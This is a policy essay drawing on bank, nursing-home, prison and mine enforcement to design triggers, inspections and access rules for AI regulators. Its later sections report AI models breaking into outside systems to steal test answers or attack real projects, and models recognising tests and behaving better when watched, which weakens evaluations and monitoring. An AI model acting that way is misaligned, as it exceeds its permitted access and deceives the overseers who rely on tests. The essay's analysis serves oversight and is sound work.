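GAO found in 2011 that measures of asset quality and liquidity helped to predict which banks would fail, and that they were better than capital at identifying banks that collapsed without ever triggering the rule. Regulators had more than 80% of the failed banks on a watch list, for over a year on average, but in many cases they took no enforcement action or waited until the last few days before the bank failed. The FDIC's inspector general recommended raising the capital thresholds, which would have forced earlier action at some banks. A higher threshold wouldn't have helped with SVB unless it had been above 12%.

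In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress required the Federal Reserve to create an early intervention system for large bank holding companies, based on forward-looking measures as well as capital. The Federal Reserve proposed a rule in 2012 but never finalised it. In 2024, GAO asked Congress to consider requiring triggers for intervention based on problems such as interest rate risk and poor management. FDIC officials told GAO that such triggers would cost little to implement, but that the warning signs from the last crisis might not matter in the next one.

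Automatic triggers could also be easy to manipulate. When SVB exceeded its own limit on interest rate risk in April 2022, it changed its assumptions about how long customers would leave their deposits. The measured risk fell, but the bonds were just as exposed to rising rates. An automatic trigger based on the bank's own model would have given it a stronger reason to do this.

### What a trigger for AI would have to measure

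The closest equivalent to a bank's capital might be the margin between what an AI model could do and what its developer's safeguards can prevent. Deaths and financial losses would be even later signals than capital, because they appear only after the harm. A useful trigger would have to rely on earlier signs, such as:

- how much the model can help with a dangerous task when testers remove its safeguards
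- how much work skilled testers need to get past those safeguards
- how often the model takes serious unauthorised actions, such as entering another company's systems
- how long the developer has left a serious known fault uncorrected

A rule might require a developer to restrict a model's answers about biological weapons within two days if testers can get substantial help with one in less than 20 hours. If a second test a week later gave the same result, the regulator would have to suspend the model. The 20-hour figure is only an illustration, and a real threshold would be difficult to choose. Bank regulators can test their thresholds against hundreds of bank failures, but AI regulators have no comparable record of catastrophes. The first consequence should therefore be mild and easy to reverse, so that a badly chosen threshold does limited damage.

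The developer shouldn't be the only one taking the measurements, given what SVB did with its model. Testers would also need to repeat them after major updates, because a model can gain new abilities much faster than a bank normally loses its capital. A trigger would cover only the dangers someone had thought to test for, so the regulator would still need the power to act on its own judgement.

A deadline for unresolved findings would be easier to introduce, because it requires no agreement on how to measure danger. In August 2023 the FDIC told its examiners to consider enforcement whenever a bank left certain serious findings uncorrected for a full examination cycle. GAO found that this rule would have required examiners to consider enforcement as early as 2019 at Signature Bank, which failed two days after SVB. The FDIC did not take enforcement action until the day before Signature failed.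 Such a deadline could tempt examiners to issue fewer findings or close them too soon, so someone outside the examination team would have to check for this. The AI Office, which prefers to start with informal dialogue, could adopt a similar rule requiring a written decision on formal measures if a serious problem remained after 30 days.

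## How an order can be obeyed without making anything safer

A company can meet every deadline a regulator sets and stay as dangerous as it was. *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) describes an American nursing home that had to add goals to its residents' care plans after an earlier round of enforcement. Staff wrote that one resident would keep food out of a purse on three days out of seven, another would smoke in the bedroom only three days a week, and a third, whose recorded problem was "upset and demanding behavior", would control it twice a day. Inspectors returned after a paramedic complained about a patient's death, and found that many residents had been getting their evening sleeping pills at 8 a.m. for three weeks. A doctor and a pharmacist had signed blank medication sheets in advance.

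Braithwaite and colleagues call this ritualism, an idea they take from the sociologist Robert Merton. People keep following the procedures for reaching a goal but lose interest in whether they reach it. Inspectors can do the same. The inspectors at this home thought it should probably close, but they took only weak action because a lawyer had recently given them such a hard time over another case that they didn't want a second fight.

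Ritualism explains only part of formal compliance, because some managers know perfectly well that the danger is still there. A company has at least four ways to satisfy an order without removing the danger:

- fix only the instance the inspector cited
- correct the problem, then relapse
- produce a plan or document in place of a change
- hide the hazard

A manager can slip back into old practices or write an empty plan without meaning to deceive anyone, but hiding a hazard is deliberate. A single countermeasure is therefore unlikely to work against all four problems.

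### Fixing only what the inspector cited

In US nursing homes, a short deadline can lead to a narrow fix. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs two large public health insurance programmes that pay for nursing home care, and it contracts with states to inspect the homes. An inspector's most serious finding is "immediate jeopardy", meaning a home's failings have caused, or are likely to cause, death or serious injury. If the home doesn't correct the problem within 23 days of the end of the inspection, CMS must expel it from both programmes. The limit is six months for less serious problems. The loss of income can force an expelled home to close, although expulsion itself isn't an order to close.

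The 23-day deadline covers only the immediate jeopardy. GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2007) describes a Texas home that CMS planned to expel on 18 April 2001. The home corrected the problems that had caused the immediate jeopardy, and CMS postponed the date to June. Inspectors kept finding other problems, including mistreatment or neglect of residents, but CMS postponed the date twice more. It cancelled the expulsion once the home had corrected those problems too. Inspectors later cited the home for eight more failings that harmed residents, including poor prevention or treatment of pressure sores and employing convicted abusers. The home closed voluntarily in 2004.

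Clear orders make narrow fixes easier. HSE wants its notices to be specific enough for a company to see when it has complied, which is fair to the company but also lets it see the minimum it must do. Braithwaite and colleagues describe a similar problem with rules. American nursing home companies complained that inspectors applied broad standards inconsistently, while consumer groups complained that nobody could enforce them, so both sides supported splitting the standards into narrower ones. By 1986 there were over 500 federal standards. Inspectors typically got no extra time for new rules, so they checked the older ones less carefully.

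Broad standards can work better than their critics feared. Australia used far fewer and broader standards for its care homes, and independent ratings of compliance had reliability scores of 0.93 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement. A regulator could therefore probably set a condition such as "residents get the right medicine at the right time" without the result depending on which inspector judged it.

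Regulators usually counter this by making the company find and remove the underlying cause. The Mine Act requires this step before an area closed for imminent danger can reopen. CMS can impose a "directed plan of correction", which tells a nursing home what it must do. *CMS’s Special Focus Facility Program for Nursing Homes* (2025), by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), describes one such plan, which required a home to analyse the root cause of an immediate jeopardy finding, audit its procedures against industry standards and hire an outside consultant. The state agency thought the plan had worked, and a few other states also praised root-cause analysis.

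That is encouraging, but it is mostly the opinion of officials who used the method. CMS fined homes far more often than it directed their plans, whether or not the homes later kept their improvements, so it is hard to tell how much the plans contributed. Yorio and colleagues provide the best figures, for mines that failed to follow up after an injury, but even those are based on too few citations to be reliable.

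### Correcting and relapsing

GAO followed 63 nursing homes with a history of harming residents, in four states, from 2000 to 2005. Of these, 31 went in and out of compliance more than once, 19 did so at least four times, and eight at least seven times. After correcting their problems, homes stayed in compliance for a median of 133 days. In 28% of cases, inspectors found the home out of compliance again within 60 days.

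Even 133 days probably overstates how long a home stayed in compliance, because GAO dated each relapse from the inspection that found it, and the violations may have resumed weeks earlier.

One Michigan home went through nine periods of non-compliance that lasted 1,060 days in total, nearly half of the six years. Inspectors cited it for poor prevention or treatment of pressure sores in the first, third, eighth and ninth periods, and found immediate jeopardy in the fourth and seventh. The home was still open in November 2006, even though CMS had fined it in every period, once at $10,000 a day, and had refused to pay for new residents in eight of them.

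CMS already had a policy against this. After earlier GAO reports described "yo-yo" compliance, it began requiring immediate sanctions for homes that harmed residents at successive inspections. But "immediate" meant that CMS had to announce the sanction immediately. When it refused to pay for new residents, the refusal usually began more than a month after the inspection, and a home that corrected the problem first could avoid it. The policy also had two strange loopholes:

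- a second serious finding didn't count if the home still hadn't corrected the first
- one routine inspection without a serious finding cleared the home's record

Of the 27 homes that met the policy's criteria, 18 met them again later.

The homes' average number of recorded serious deficiencies fell from 1.8 in the first three years to 0.7 in the next three, but GAO couldn't tell whether care had improved or inspectors had become less likely to report harm. CMS worried that the immediate sanctions policy had made states more reluctant to cite serious problems. Any rule that automatically penalizes a finding carries this risk.

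The newer evidence comes from a programme with a stricter test for release. CMS puts up to 88 of the country's worst nursing homes into its Special Focus Facility programme and has them inspected at least every six months. A home can leave after two consecutive routine inspections without a serious deficiency, provided inspectors investigating complaints don't find one either. Between 2013 and 2022, 495 homes left this way. Within three years, inspectors found a new serious deficiency at 318 of them (64%). At about 120 of those 318 (38%), they found immediate jeopardy. One Ohio home spent 20 months in the programme and then had 25 serious deficiencies in three years.

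The 64% figure may be less bad than it sounds, because serious deficiencies are common everywhere. In 2005, routine inspections found harm to residents or immediate jeopardy at about 17% of all US homes. If every home had that chance each year, independently of its past record, 43% would have at least one such finding in three years. HHS OIG also counted some less severe problems, which would raise the comparable figure for ordinary homes. Many of the homes that relapsed may therefore have improved from terrible to below average. But it is hard to excuse immediate jeopardy at about a quarter of the homes that had just passed the test.

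One problem is that a home can pass two inspections by luck. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unchanged home has a 40% chance of passing any inspection and a reformed home has a 90% chance. Both are inspected every six months and leave once they pass enough inspections in a row.

| Rule for release | Unchanged home: chance of release within three years | Reformed home: chance of release within three years |
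|---|---|---|
| Two clean inspections in a row | 50% | Over 99% |
| Four clean inspections in a row | 6% | 79% |

The longer rule is much better at keeping unchanged homes in the programme, but it also keeps about one in five reformed homes there for more than three years. That may be acceptable when the only burden is extra inspections. It would be much harder to defend if an order had shut the business down, and a closed business couldn't pass the test anyway because it can't demonstrate years of safe operation. A regulator that wants to see sustained performance after an immediate order has to let the company restart and keep monitoring it.

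In October 2022, CMS began monitoring nursing homes for three years after they left the programme and said it might impose tougher sanctions on those that relapsed. The inspector general's study ended too early to show whether this helped.

The study suggests that staffing is also worth watching. Three years after leaving, the homes that had kept their improvements provided 3.87 hours of nursing care per resident per day, almost 20 minutes more than the 3.56 hours at the others. This doesn't prove that extra staff caused the better results, since well-run homes may also find it easier to recruit. But staffing costs money every day, so it is harder to fake than a repair before an inspection.

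Of the homes sanctioned while in the programme, 86% were fined, with a median total of $9,750; 37% received a directed plan of correction, and 15% had to train their staff. The HHS inspector general recommended more sanctions that require changes in how a home operates. CMS disagreed, and the inspector general closed the recommendation as unimplemented in June 2026.

### A plan in place of a change

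The prisons inspectorate for England and Wales can't give governors orders, but when it finds very serious problems it can issue an Urgent Notification, a public letter from the chief inspector to the justice secretary. According to HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Urgent Notifications and IRPs*, the letter goes out within seven days of the end of the inspection, and the justice secretary then has 28 days to reply publicly, explaining how conditions will improve.

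This escalation is fast, but it only requires the government to produce a document within 28 days. The Ministry of Justice's *The Urgent Notification process* gives officials until day 21 to diagnose the problems and agree actions, and until day 27 to prepare the response. They keep to the timetable well. Inspectors issued a second notification about Oakhill, a secure centre for children, on 31 July 2025, and the justice secretary published a response and action plan exactly 28 days later, according to *Second urgent notification for Oakhill Secure Training Centre* (2025).

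Woodhill, a high-security prison in Milton Keynes, received its first Urgent Notification in September 2023. When inspectors returned in March 2026, they rated it "poor" for safety, purposeful activity and preparation for release, and "not sufficiently good" for respect, which covers living conditions and how staff treat prisoners. HM Inspectorate of Prisons (2026) judged the results "even worse" overall than in 2023. Violence against staff had risen by 45%, according to The Justice Gap's *‘Frightening’ levels of violence found at HMP Woodhill and HMP Swaleside* (2026). The chief inspector, Charlie Taylor, said in HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Violence and drugs* (2026) that the problems had proved intractable despite the support Woodhill received after the first notification. He issued a second one, and Lammy, the justice secretary, replied on 15 April in *Urgent Notification* (2026).

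Woodhill isn't an isolated case. Five adult prisons received notifications in 2018 and 2019: Nottingham, Exeter, Birmingham, Bedford and Bristol. By the end of 2023, Exeter, Bedford and Bristol had each received another.

Birmingham did better, and the government did much more there than require an action plan. In August 2018 it took over the running of the prison from the security company G4S, moved about 300 prisoners out and brought in extra officers. When inspectors carried out a full inspection in early 2023, they found that the prison had improved. One prison can't show which of these changes mattered, but each changed the conditions staff worked in. An action plan is less likely to work if the prison still has the same number of inmates and too few experienced officers.

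These results don't prove that notifications are useless, because prisons were getting worse generally. In its annual report for 2025–26, the inspectorate found that violence had risen in two-thirds of the men's prisons it inspected, according to The Justice Gap's *Prisoners locked up 22 hours a day as drugs spread through jails* (2026). Woodhill might have deteriorated even more without the attention. But inspectors issue a notification when a prison is at or near its worst. Regression to the mean should make the next inspection look better even if the plan achieves nothing, so three repeat notifications out of five is a poor record.

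The inspectorate separates plans from results well. Eight to 12 months after the inspection, it reviews progress on up to about 15 concerns and gives each concern one of four grades. If leaders have started to carry out a realistic plan but conditions for prisoners have improved too slowly or not at all, the grade is "insufficient progress". A prison can get "reasonable progress" only if outcomes have started to improve. An AI regulator could likewise refuse to count a revised safety policy as progress until tests of the model gave better results.

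The weakness is that the inspectorate announces these reviews at least three months in advance. Braithwaite and colleagues saw managers at some nursing homes use far less warning to bring in extra staff, flowers, pets and entertainers, and to fill gaps in the records. This happened before announced inspections in Australia, and before American ones when somebody had tipped off the home. In 2005 the researchers accidentally arrived half an hour early for an inspection in Sydney and found staff spraying the whole building with fragrance to cover the smell of urine.

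Those observations cover what homes did before a visit, so they don't show how many failings inspectors missed as a result. Bringing in extra staff for a day would distort an inspection of staffing, but three months' notice isn't enough to hide a crumbling prison wing. Advance notice also lets inspectors arrange interviews and collect data. A sensible compromise would be to announce the full review and add a short unannounced visit before it.

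### Hiding the hazard at Upper Big Branch

On 5 April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. It was the worst American coal mining disaster in 40 years. Inspectors had used their power to issue immediate orders there very often. In 2009 alone, the Mine Safety and Health Administration issued 48 withdrawal orders to the mine's operator, a subsidiary of Massey Energy.

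The mine had also been through a cycle like those in the nursing homes. In December 2007, MSHA warned the operator that it might issue a pattern-of-violations notice, which would have brought a withdrawal order for every new serious violation. Serious violations fell enough for the mine to avoid the notice, then rose sharply in 2009. MSHA's screening should have flagged the mine for a second warning, but the computer error left it off the list.

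MSHA's accident report, by Page, Watkins and colleagues, in *Fatal Underground Mine Explosion*, traces the disaster to a series of ordinary violations:

1. Methane probably leaked from cracks in the floor and collected at one end of the coal face. The operator had installed one row of extra roof supports there instead of the two its safety plan required, and a roof fall had restricted the airflow that should have carried the gas away.
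2. The machine cutting the coal had worn bits, which probably left streaks of hot metal on the sandstone. Seven of the water sprays that should have cooled them were missing. The methane caught fire.
3. About two minutes later, the flame reached a larger pocket of methane and caused a small explosion.
4. That explosion ignited coal dust, which the operator had allowed to build up for weeks and months. Covering the dust with enough crushed rock would have stopped the explosion from spreading, but the operator had used far too little. Miners died as far as 5,000 feet from where the fire started.

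An inspector at the coal face could have seen most of this, so the company had surface staff warn the crews underground whenever inspectors arrived, giving the crews time to fix or hide hazards. The company also changed the ventilation in the areas inspectors planned to visit. Dispatchers testified that managers had threatened them with consequences if they didn't pass on the warnings. Giving such warnings was illegal, and in October 2011 a federal court convicted the mine's former head of security of lying to investigators about the practice.

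The records were unreliable too. The law required the operator to list every hazard in an examination book that inspectors and miners could read. Managers kept a second set of books on production and maintenance, and some hazards appeared only there, including the removal of water sprays from the cutting machine. An audit after the explosion found that the mine had had twice as many accidents in 2009 as the operator had reported. Anyone who used the company's figures to judge whether the withdrawal orders were working would have been badly misled.

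Miners could have told MSHA what was happening, and the law protected them if they did. MSHA also ran an anonymous hotline. But in the roughly four years before the explosion, it received no complaints about conditions underground. Miners had good reason to keep quiet. When one foreman stopped production to fix the ventilation, a witness heard the president of the operating company threaten to get rid of the whole crew. Another foreman was suspended for delaying production by an hour or two to make safety corrections.

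Concealment doesn't explain everything. The official books, which inspectors could read, also listed hazards that the operator had left uncorrected. Methane had burst through the mine's floor in 2003 and 2004, and MSHA's own technical staff had written memoranda about it. MSHA (2012) reviewed its own conduct and found that inspectors and supervisors had often failed to follow the agency's procedures. Some of these failings had already come up in audits of the same MSHA district. An independent panel that assessed the review went further and concluded that timely enforcement would have made the explosion less likely and might have prevented it.

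Some of the 48 orders in 2009 may have prevented earlier accidents. But each order dealt with only one area or violation, and Page and colleagues thought the root cause was the company's policy of putting production before safety. Each order also reduced the company's production, which made a warning from the gate more valuable.

Unannounced visits weren't enough at Upper Big Branch, because word could reach the miners underground before the inspector did. After the explosion, MSHA inspectors began taking control of mines' phones when they arrived for some impact inspections. MSHA's injury figures for those inspections can't show whether this helped. A surprise visit may help even less with an AI model, which can behave differently when it detects a test.

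Protecting staff who talk takes more than a law against retaliation, which the miners already had. A hotline requires someone to decide to call, and at a small site managers may guess who did. Inspectors could instead interview a random selection of staff in private at every visit, so that talking to an inspector wouldn't single anyone out. They might learn a lot this way. After the accident, investigators interviewed 269 people and learned about the warnings and the threats, although by then many of the managers' threats had lost their force. A regulator should also be suspicious when staff at a company with a terrible inspection record make no complaints.

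Comparing records that a company keeps for different purposes might have been the most effective check. The second set of books was useful to managers because it was accurate enough to run the mine. A manager who wants a broken machine repaired has to tell the maintenance crew what is wrong with it, so an inspector who has the right to see maintenance records can compare them with the safety book.

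### What a narrow fix can buy

A temporary or partial fix can still save someone's life. In a California nursing home that GAO reviewed, a resident choked to death because the suction machines were missing parts. Inspectors arrived unannounced two days later and found that the home still had no working machine. Making it repair one by the end of the day might have saved the next resident who choked, though it would have done nothing about other problems there (the home had 173 deficiencies in six years).

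Temporary fixes can also be worth repeating. If a correction lasts four months, residents are protected for four months a year when inspectors return annually to demand it again, and for eight when they return every six months. State officials told GAO that improvements after a sanction might last about six months, so two well-timed visits a year could keep a home in reasonable shape almost permanently. This is inefficient, but it may be better than closing the home. CMS expelled only two of the 63 homes for poor quality, partly because moving frail residents can harm them and there may be no other home nearby.

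A narrow fix is hardest to defend when the regulator then closes the matter, as CMS did when one clean inspection cleared a home's record. British inspectors can avoid this by serving an improvement notice alongside a prohibition notice. An AI regulator could similarly let a developer restart once it had blocked a known way around a model's safeguards, as with the classifier fix that ended the 2026 order against Anthropic. Meanwhile, a second order could give the developer two months to show that the model could resist similar attacks. If the developer failed, the regulator could stop the model again without starting a new case.

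## What inspectors must know and be able to see

A regulator that orders a company to fix something must be able to tell whether the fix worked, and inspectors vary in how well they can do that. Economists often model regulation as a contest between a single regulator and a better-informed company, whose information advantage is fixed from the start. *Regulator Heterogeneity and Endogenous Efforts to Close the Information Asymmetry Gap* (Macher, Mayo and Nickerson, 2011) compared this model with inspection records from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and found that it fitted badly. FDA inspectors differ from one another, and their own efforts partly determine how much of the company's advantage remains. Two inspectors with the same powers can therefore reach different findings at the same factory.

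### Inspectors who keep coming back

The clearest figures come from restaurant inspections. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2018) used Florida records from 2003 to 2010 and found that inspectors who were new to a restaurant reported 27% more violations than inspectors who had been there before. Part of the gap exists because inspectors care about different things, and restaurants learn to fix what their usual inspector cares about. After adjusting for those differences, a new inspector still reported 13% to 18% more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit, probably because people look harder the first time.

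They ruled out the explanation that inspectors deliberately go easy on businesses they have come to know. An honest inspector can miss things just because the place is familiar, so rules against corruption wouldn't help much, but rotating inspectors might.

Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, studied medical device recalls, which are a closer measure of harm than restaurant violations, since more violations in a kitchen don't necessarily mean more illness. They found that inspection results predicted later recalls less well when the same FDA investigator kept returning to a plant.

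Inspectors' schedules matter too, partly because tired inspectors find less. Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors’ schedules could end many violations* (2018) reports an estimate that better schedules could prevent 19 million foodborne illnesses a year in the United States. That is hard to believe, because it would be 40% of the roughly 48 million cases that US health officials estimate occur each year.

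### Who pays the checker

An inspector who sees a problem also has to be willing to report it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants that could cause serious pollution had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and send the results to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high readings risked losing a customer.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this system for two years at about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them a flat fee from a central fund and sent engineers to repeat some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

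Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Under the new one, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was complying. The plants then cut their pollution, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest ones. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. But it traces the effect of more honest reports through to lower pollution, which few studies of inspection do.

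Most current plans for outside checks on AI look more like the old Gujarat system, in which companies hired their own auditors. The six companies that promised the White House outside audits will hire their own auditors, and under the FRONTIER Act the largest developers would hire their own licensed assessors. A regulator could avoid this conflict of interest by charging developers a fee, choosing the auditor itself and repeating a sample of the tests.

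METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models and reviews developers' safety claims, accepts no payment from the companies. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that it is funded by donations, although developers give it free access to their models. A developer that disliked METR's findings could still withdraw that access. Nothing suggests that this risk has softened METR's reports, some of which have been quite critical.

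### Choosing where to look

A second experiment in Gujarat used the regulator's own inspectors. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants. They also assigned the extra visits at random, so the inspectors couldn't choose where to make them.

Compliance improved only slightly. The extra visits found fewer extreme polluters than the inspectors' usual visits, because the inspectors already had a good idea which plants those were. The regulator normally inspected half of the plants less than once a year, but might inspect those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The researchers estimated that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

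This seems to conflict with the Florida results, since inspectors learn where to look by going back to the same places. A regulator can get some of both benefits if it shares its knowledge of each company among its staff and rotates the inspectors. It should probably also keep a few random visits, because inspectors who only check what they already suspect won't learn about other dangers.

Rotating inspectors is harder with AI because there are only a handful of frontier developers, and a new team might need weeks to understand one company's systems before it noticed anything useful. But the failures at Silicon Valley Bank and Davis-Besse show how dangerous it can be for inspectors to settle into a good opinion of a company, so it would be worth including at least one newcomer in each major evaluation.

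### The people AI regulators have

The AI Office's unit for evaluating the most capable models had 36 people when the office's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. A Commission official gave Soares a similar figure for the AI safety team, 38 of the office's 145 staff, and said another 34 were in the team for regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement posts, but these depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

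Christoph cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. If all 38 new posts went to the safety and compliance teams, those teams would have 110 people in total. Not all of them would work on frontier models, so the shortfall is probably larger than 50 people.

METR's recent work gives a more concrete idea of what inspectors need. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Placing six people at each of five frontier developers would take 30 of the 36 people in the AI Office's evaluation unit, leaving six to cover everyone else. The office could hire outside experts, but METR, the developers and other governments are competing for the same people.

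Skilled staff also need access to the models. The Next Web reported just before the powers took effect that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled for months to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The Commission promised a plan for structured access, and since August it has also been able to fine a provider that refuses. But it would need to know which model to ask for, and developers don't announce every model they train.

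A larger inspection team could also make an existing power more effective. On oil platforms in the Gulf of Mexico, adding an inspector appeared to lead to more shutdowns under the same rules. More accurate findings would make immediate orders easier to justify.

### How Brussels learned about the July breach

The two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were apparently trying to steal the hidden answers to the test they were taking. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", The Next Web reports. The AI Office may have heard sooner, but it would not gain the power to compel OpenAI to answer questions about the breach for nearly two weeks, so at first it had to rely on what the company chose to tell it.

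Requiring developers to report such incidents would help, but they can only report what they know about. Anthropic found its own three break-ins that month by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, and discovered a fourth break-in, from January.

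Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewed those. The company found the same four incidents again, and no others that were as serious. This was a much better search, but it relied on a model to judge the behaviour of closely related models. An outside inspector could check it with little effort by reading a random sample of transcripts from each stage, including some that the filter had rejected.

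The January incident had been in Anthropic's records for about seven months. The company could legally review those records and had a strong reason to do so after July, yet it found the incident only because an outsider had asked for files. Inspectors who request raw records can therefore be useful even when the company is being honest.

### What each level of access can establish

Inspectors of AI models can have several kinds of access, and each answers different questions.

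| Access | What an inspector can establish | What the inspector still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | What the developer claims, and whether its reasoning holds together | Whether it left out unfavourable evidence |
| Queries to the model | Whether a known fault still appears, and how the model handles new tests | What causes the fault, or what unreleased models do |
| Internals, such as the weights, the model's private reasoning and versions without safeguards | What the model could do if its safeguards failed, and sometimes whether it recognises a test | How the developer and its customers use the model |
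| Staff and logs | What the model did in real use, whether monitoring caught it and what managers knew | Anything that nobody noticed or recorded |

Legal rights don't correspond neatly to these rows. The AI Office can demand documents and source code, for example, but someone has to know which logs exist before asking for them.

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much difference access makes. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the company's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too crude to provide much evidence, and noticed that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It accepted the conclusion because it had also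 run its own tests of the model, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key area of research.

A harder question is whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims the company hadn't intended. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR and published in October, examined this question using only the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it but did neither.

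The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they had much less faith in the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

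The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring, one of the main safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review is also a poor basis for leaving a developer alone for long. A model that is safe because it can't do much may be followed within months by a more capable one, and Anthropic might not notice if the new one were dangerous. Such a review wouldn't justify an immediate order, but it would give a regulator a strong reason to ask for the logs.

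METR saw much more for an assessment published in November, spending about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Outsiders could have guessed at some of this from published test scores, but METR could also rule out faster growth in computing power as the cause and attribute most of the acceleration to AI, which would have been very hard without inside access.

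This assessment revealed another gap between what Anthropic published and what it knew. The company's public report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

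The public wording wasn't false, and Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But if a law had required a regulator to act when a developer crossed such a threshold, an official reading only the public report would have concluded that the developer hadn't crossed it yet. The private version would at least have given the official a reason to look more closely.

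### When a model recognises a test

Even complete access to a model may not show how it behaves when nobody is testing it, because it may recognize the test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have become far more capable since then. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that the ability to recognize tests, known as evaluation awareness, may be more common than the company believes.

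A model's ability to recognise tests matters most when a developer has to prove that it has fixed a fault. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to deceive its users or secretly break rules. The share of tests in which it did either fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers showed that this belief made it behave better. Some of the improvement was probably real, but some may have happened only because the model thought it was being tested.

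A simple calculation shows how badly this can mislead a regulator. Suppose a faulty model misbehaves in a share $f$ of real situations, but recognises a test with probability $r$ and always behaves well when it does. Its chance of passing $n$ tests without a single failure is

$$\bigl(1 - f(1 - r)\bigr)^n$$

If the developer's fix did nothing and the model still misbehaves in 1% of real situations, its chance of passing 1,000 tests would be:

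| How often the model recognises a test | Chance that it passes all 1,000 tests |
|---|---|
| Never | Less than 0.01% |
| 50% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 90% |

Running more tests would help if the model recognised them more or less at random. With 10,000 tests and a 90% recognition rate, the faulty model would almost certainly fail at least once. But if the regulator's tests all share a feature that lets the model recognise them, such as an unrealistic company name or an email account with no old messages, the model could pass every test, however many the regulator runs.

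A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat something real as a test. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project during an exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute found that the model's reasoning often treated real targets as simulated, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. When Anthropic questioned the model behind its January break-in, 79% of the model's answers described the real computer it had attacked as a target built for the exercise, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent*. The test's instructions had encouraged this mistake by telling the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access.

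If a model recognises that it is being tested, the results could be biased in either direction. It may be more honest than usual when a question looks like an honesty test, and more reckless than usual when the computers it is attacking look simulated. A regulator therefore can't correct for this bias by assuming that the real risk is always somewhat higher than the measured risk.

Access to a model's internals partly solves the problem of models behaving better when they suspect a test. Researchers can sometimes find the patterns inside a model that correspond to this suspicion, weaken them and run the test again. When Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, some kinds of bad behaviour became more common. The method can show that an earlier result was too favourable, but it can't guarantee that the researchers found every way the model could notice a test.

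Logs of real use may be better evidence than test results, because there is no test for the model to recognise. Suppose a fault appeared in one of every 10,000 real conversations before the fix. A random sample of 100,000 later conversations would contain about ten examples if nothing had changed, so finding none would be strong evidence that the fix had worked. The regulator would first have to let the model back into use, perhaps with a limited group of customers, and protect the privacy of the people in the conversations. This method works only for faults that are fairly common and not too harmful, so it should not be used to check whether a model still helps customers make biological weapons.

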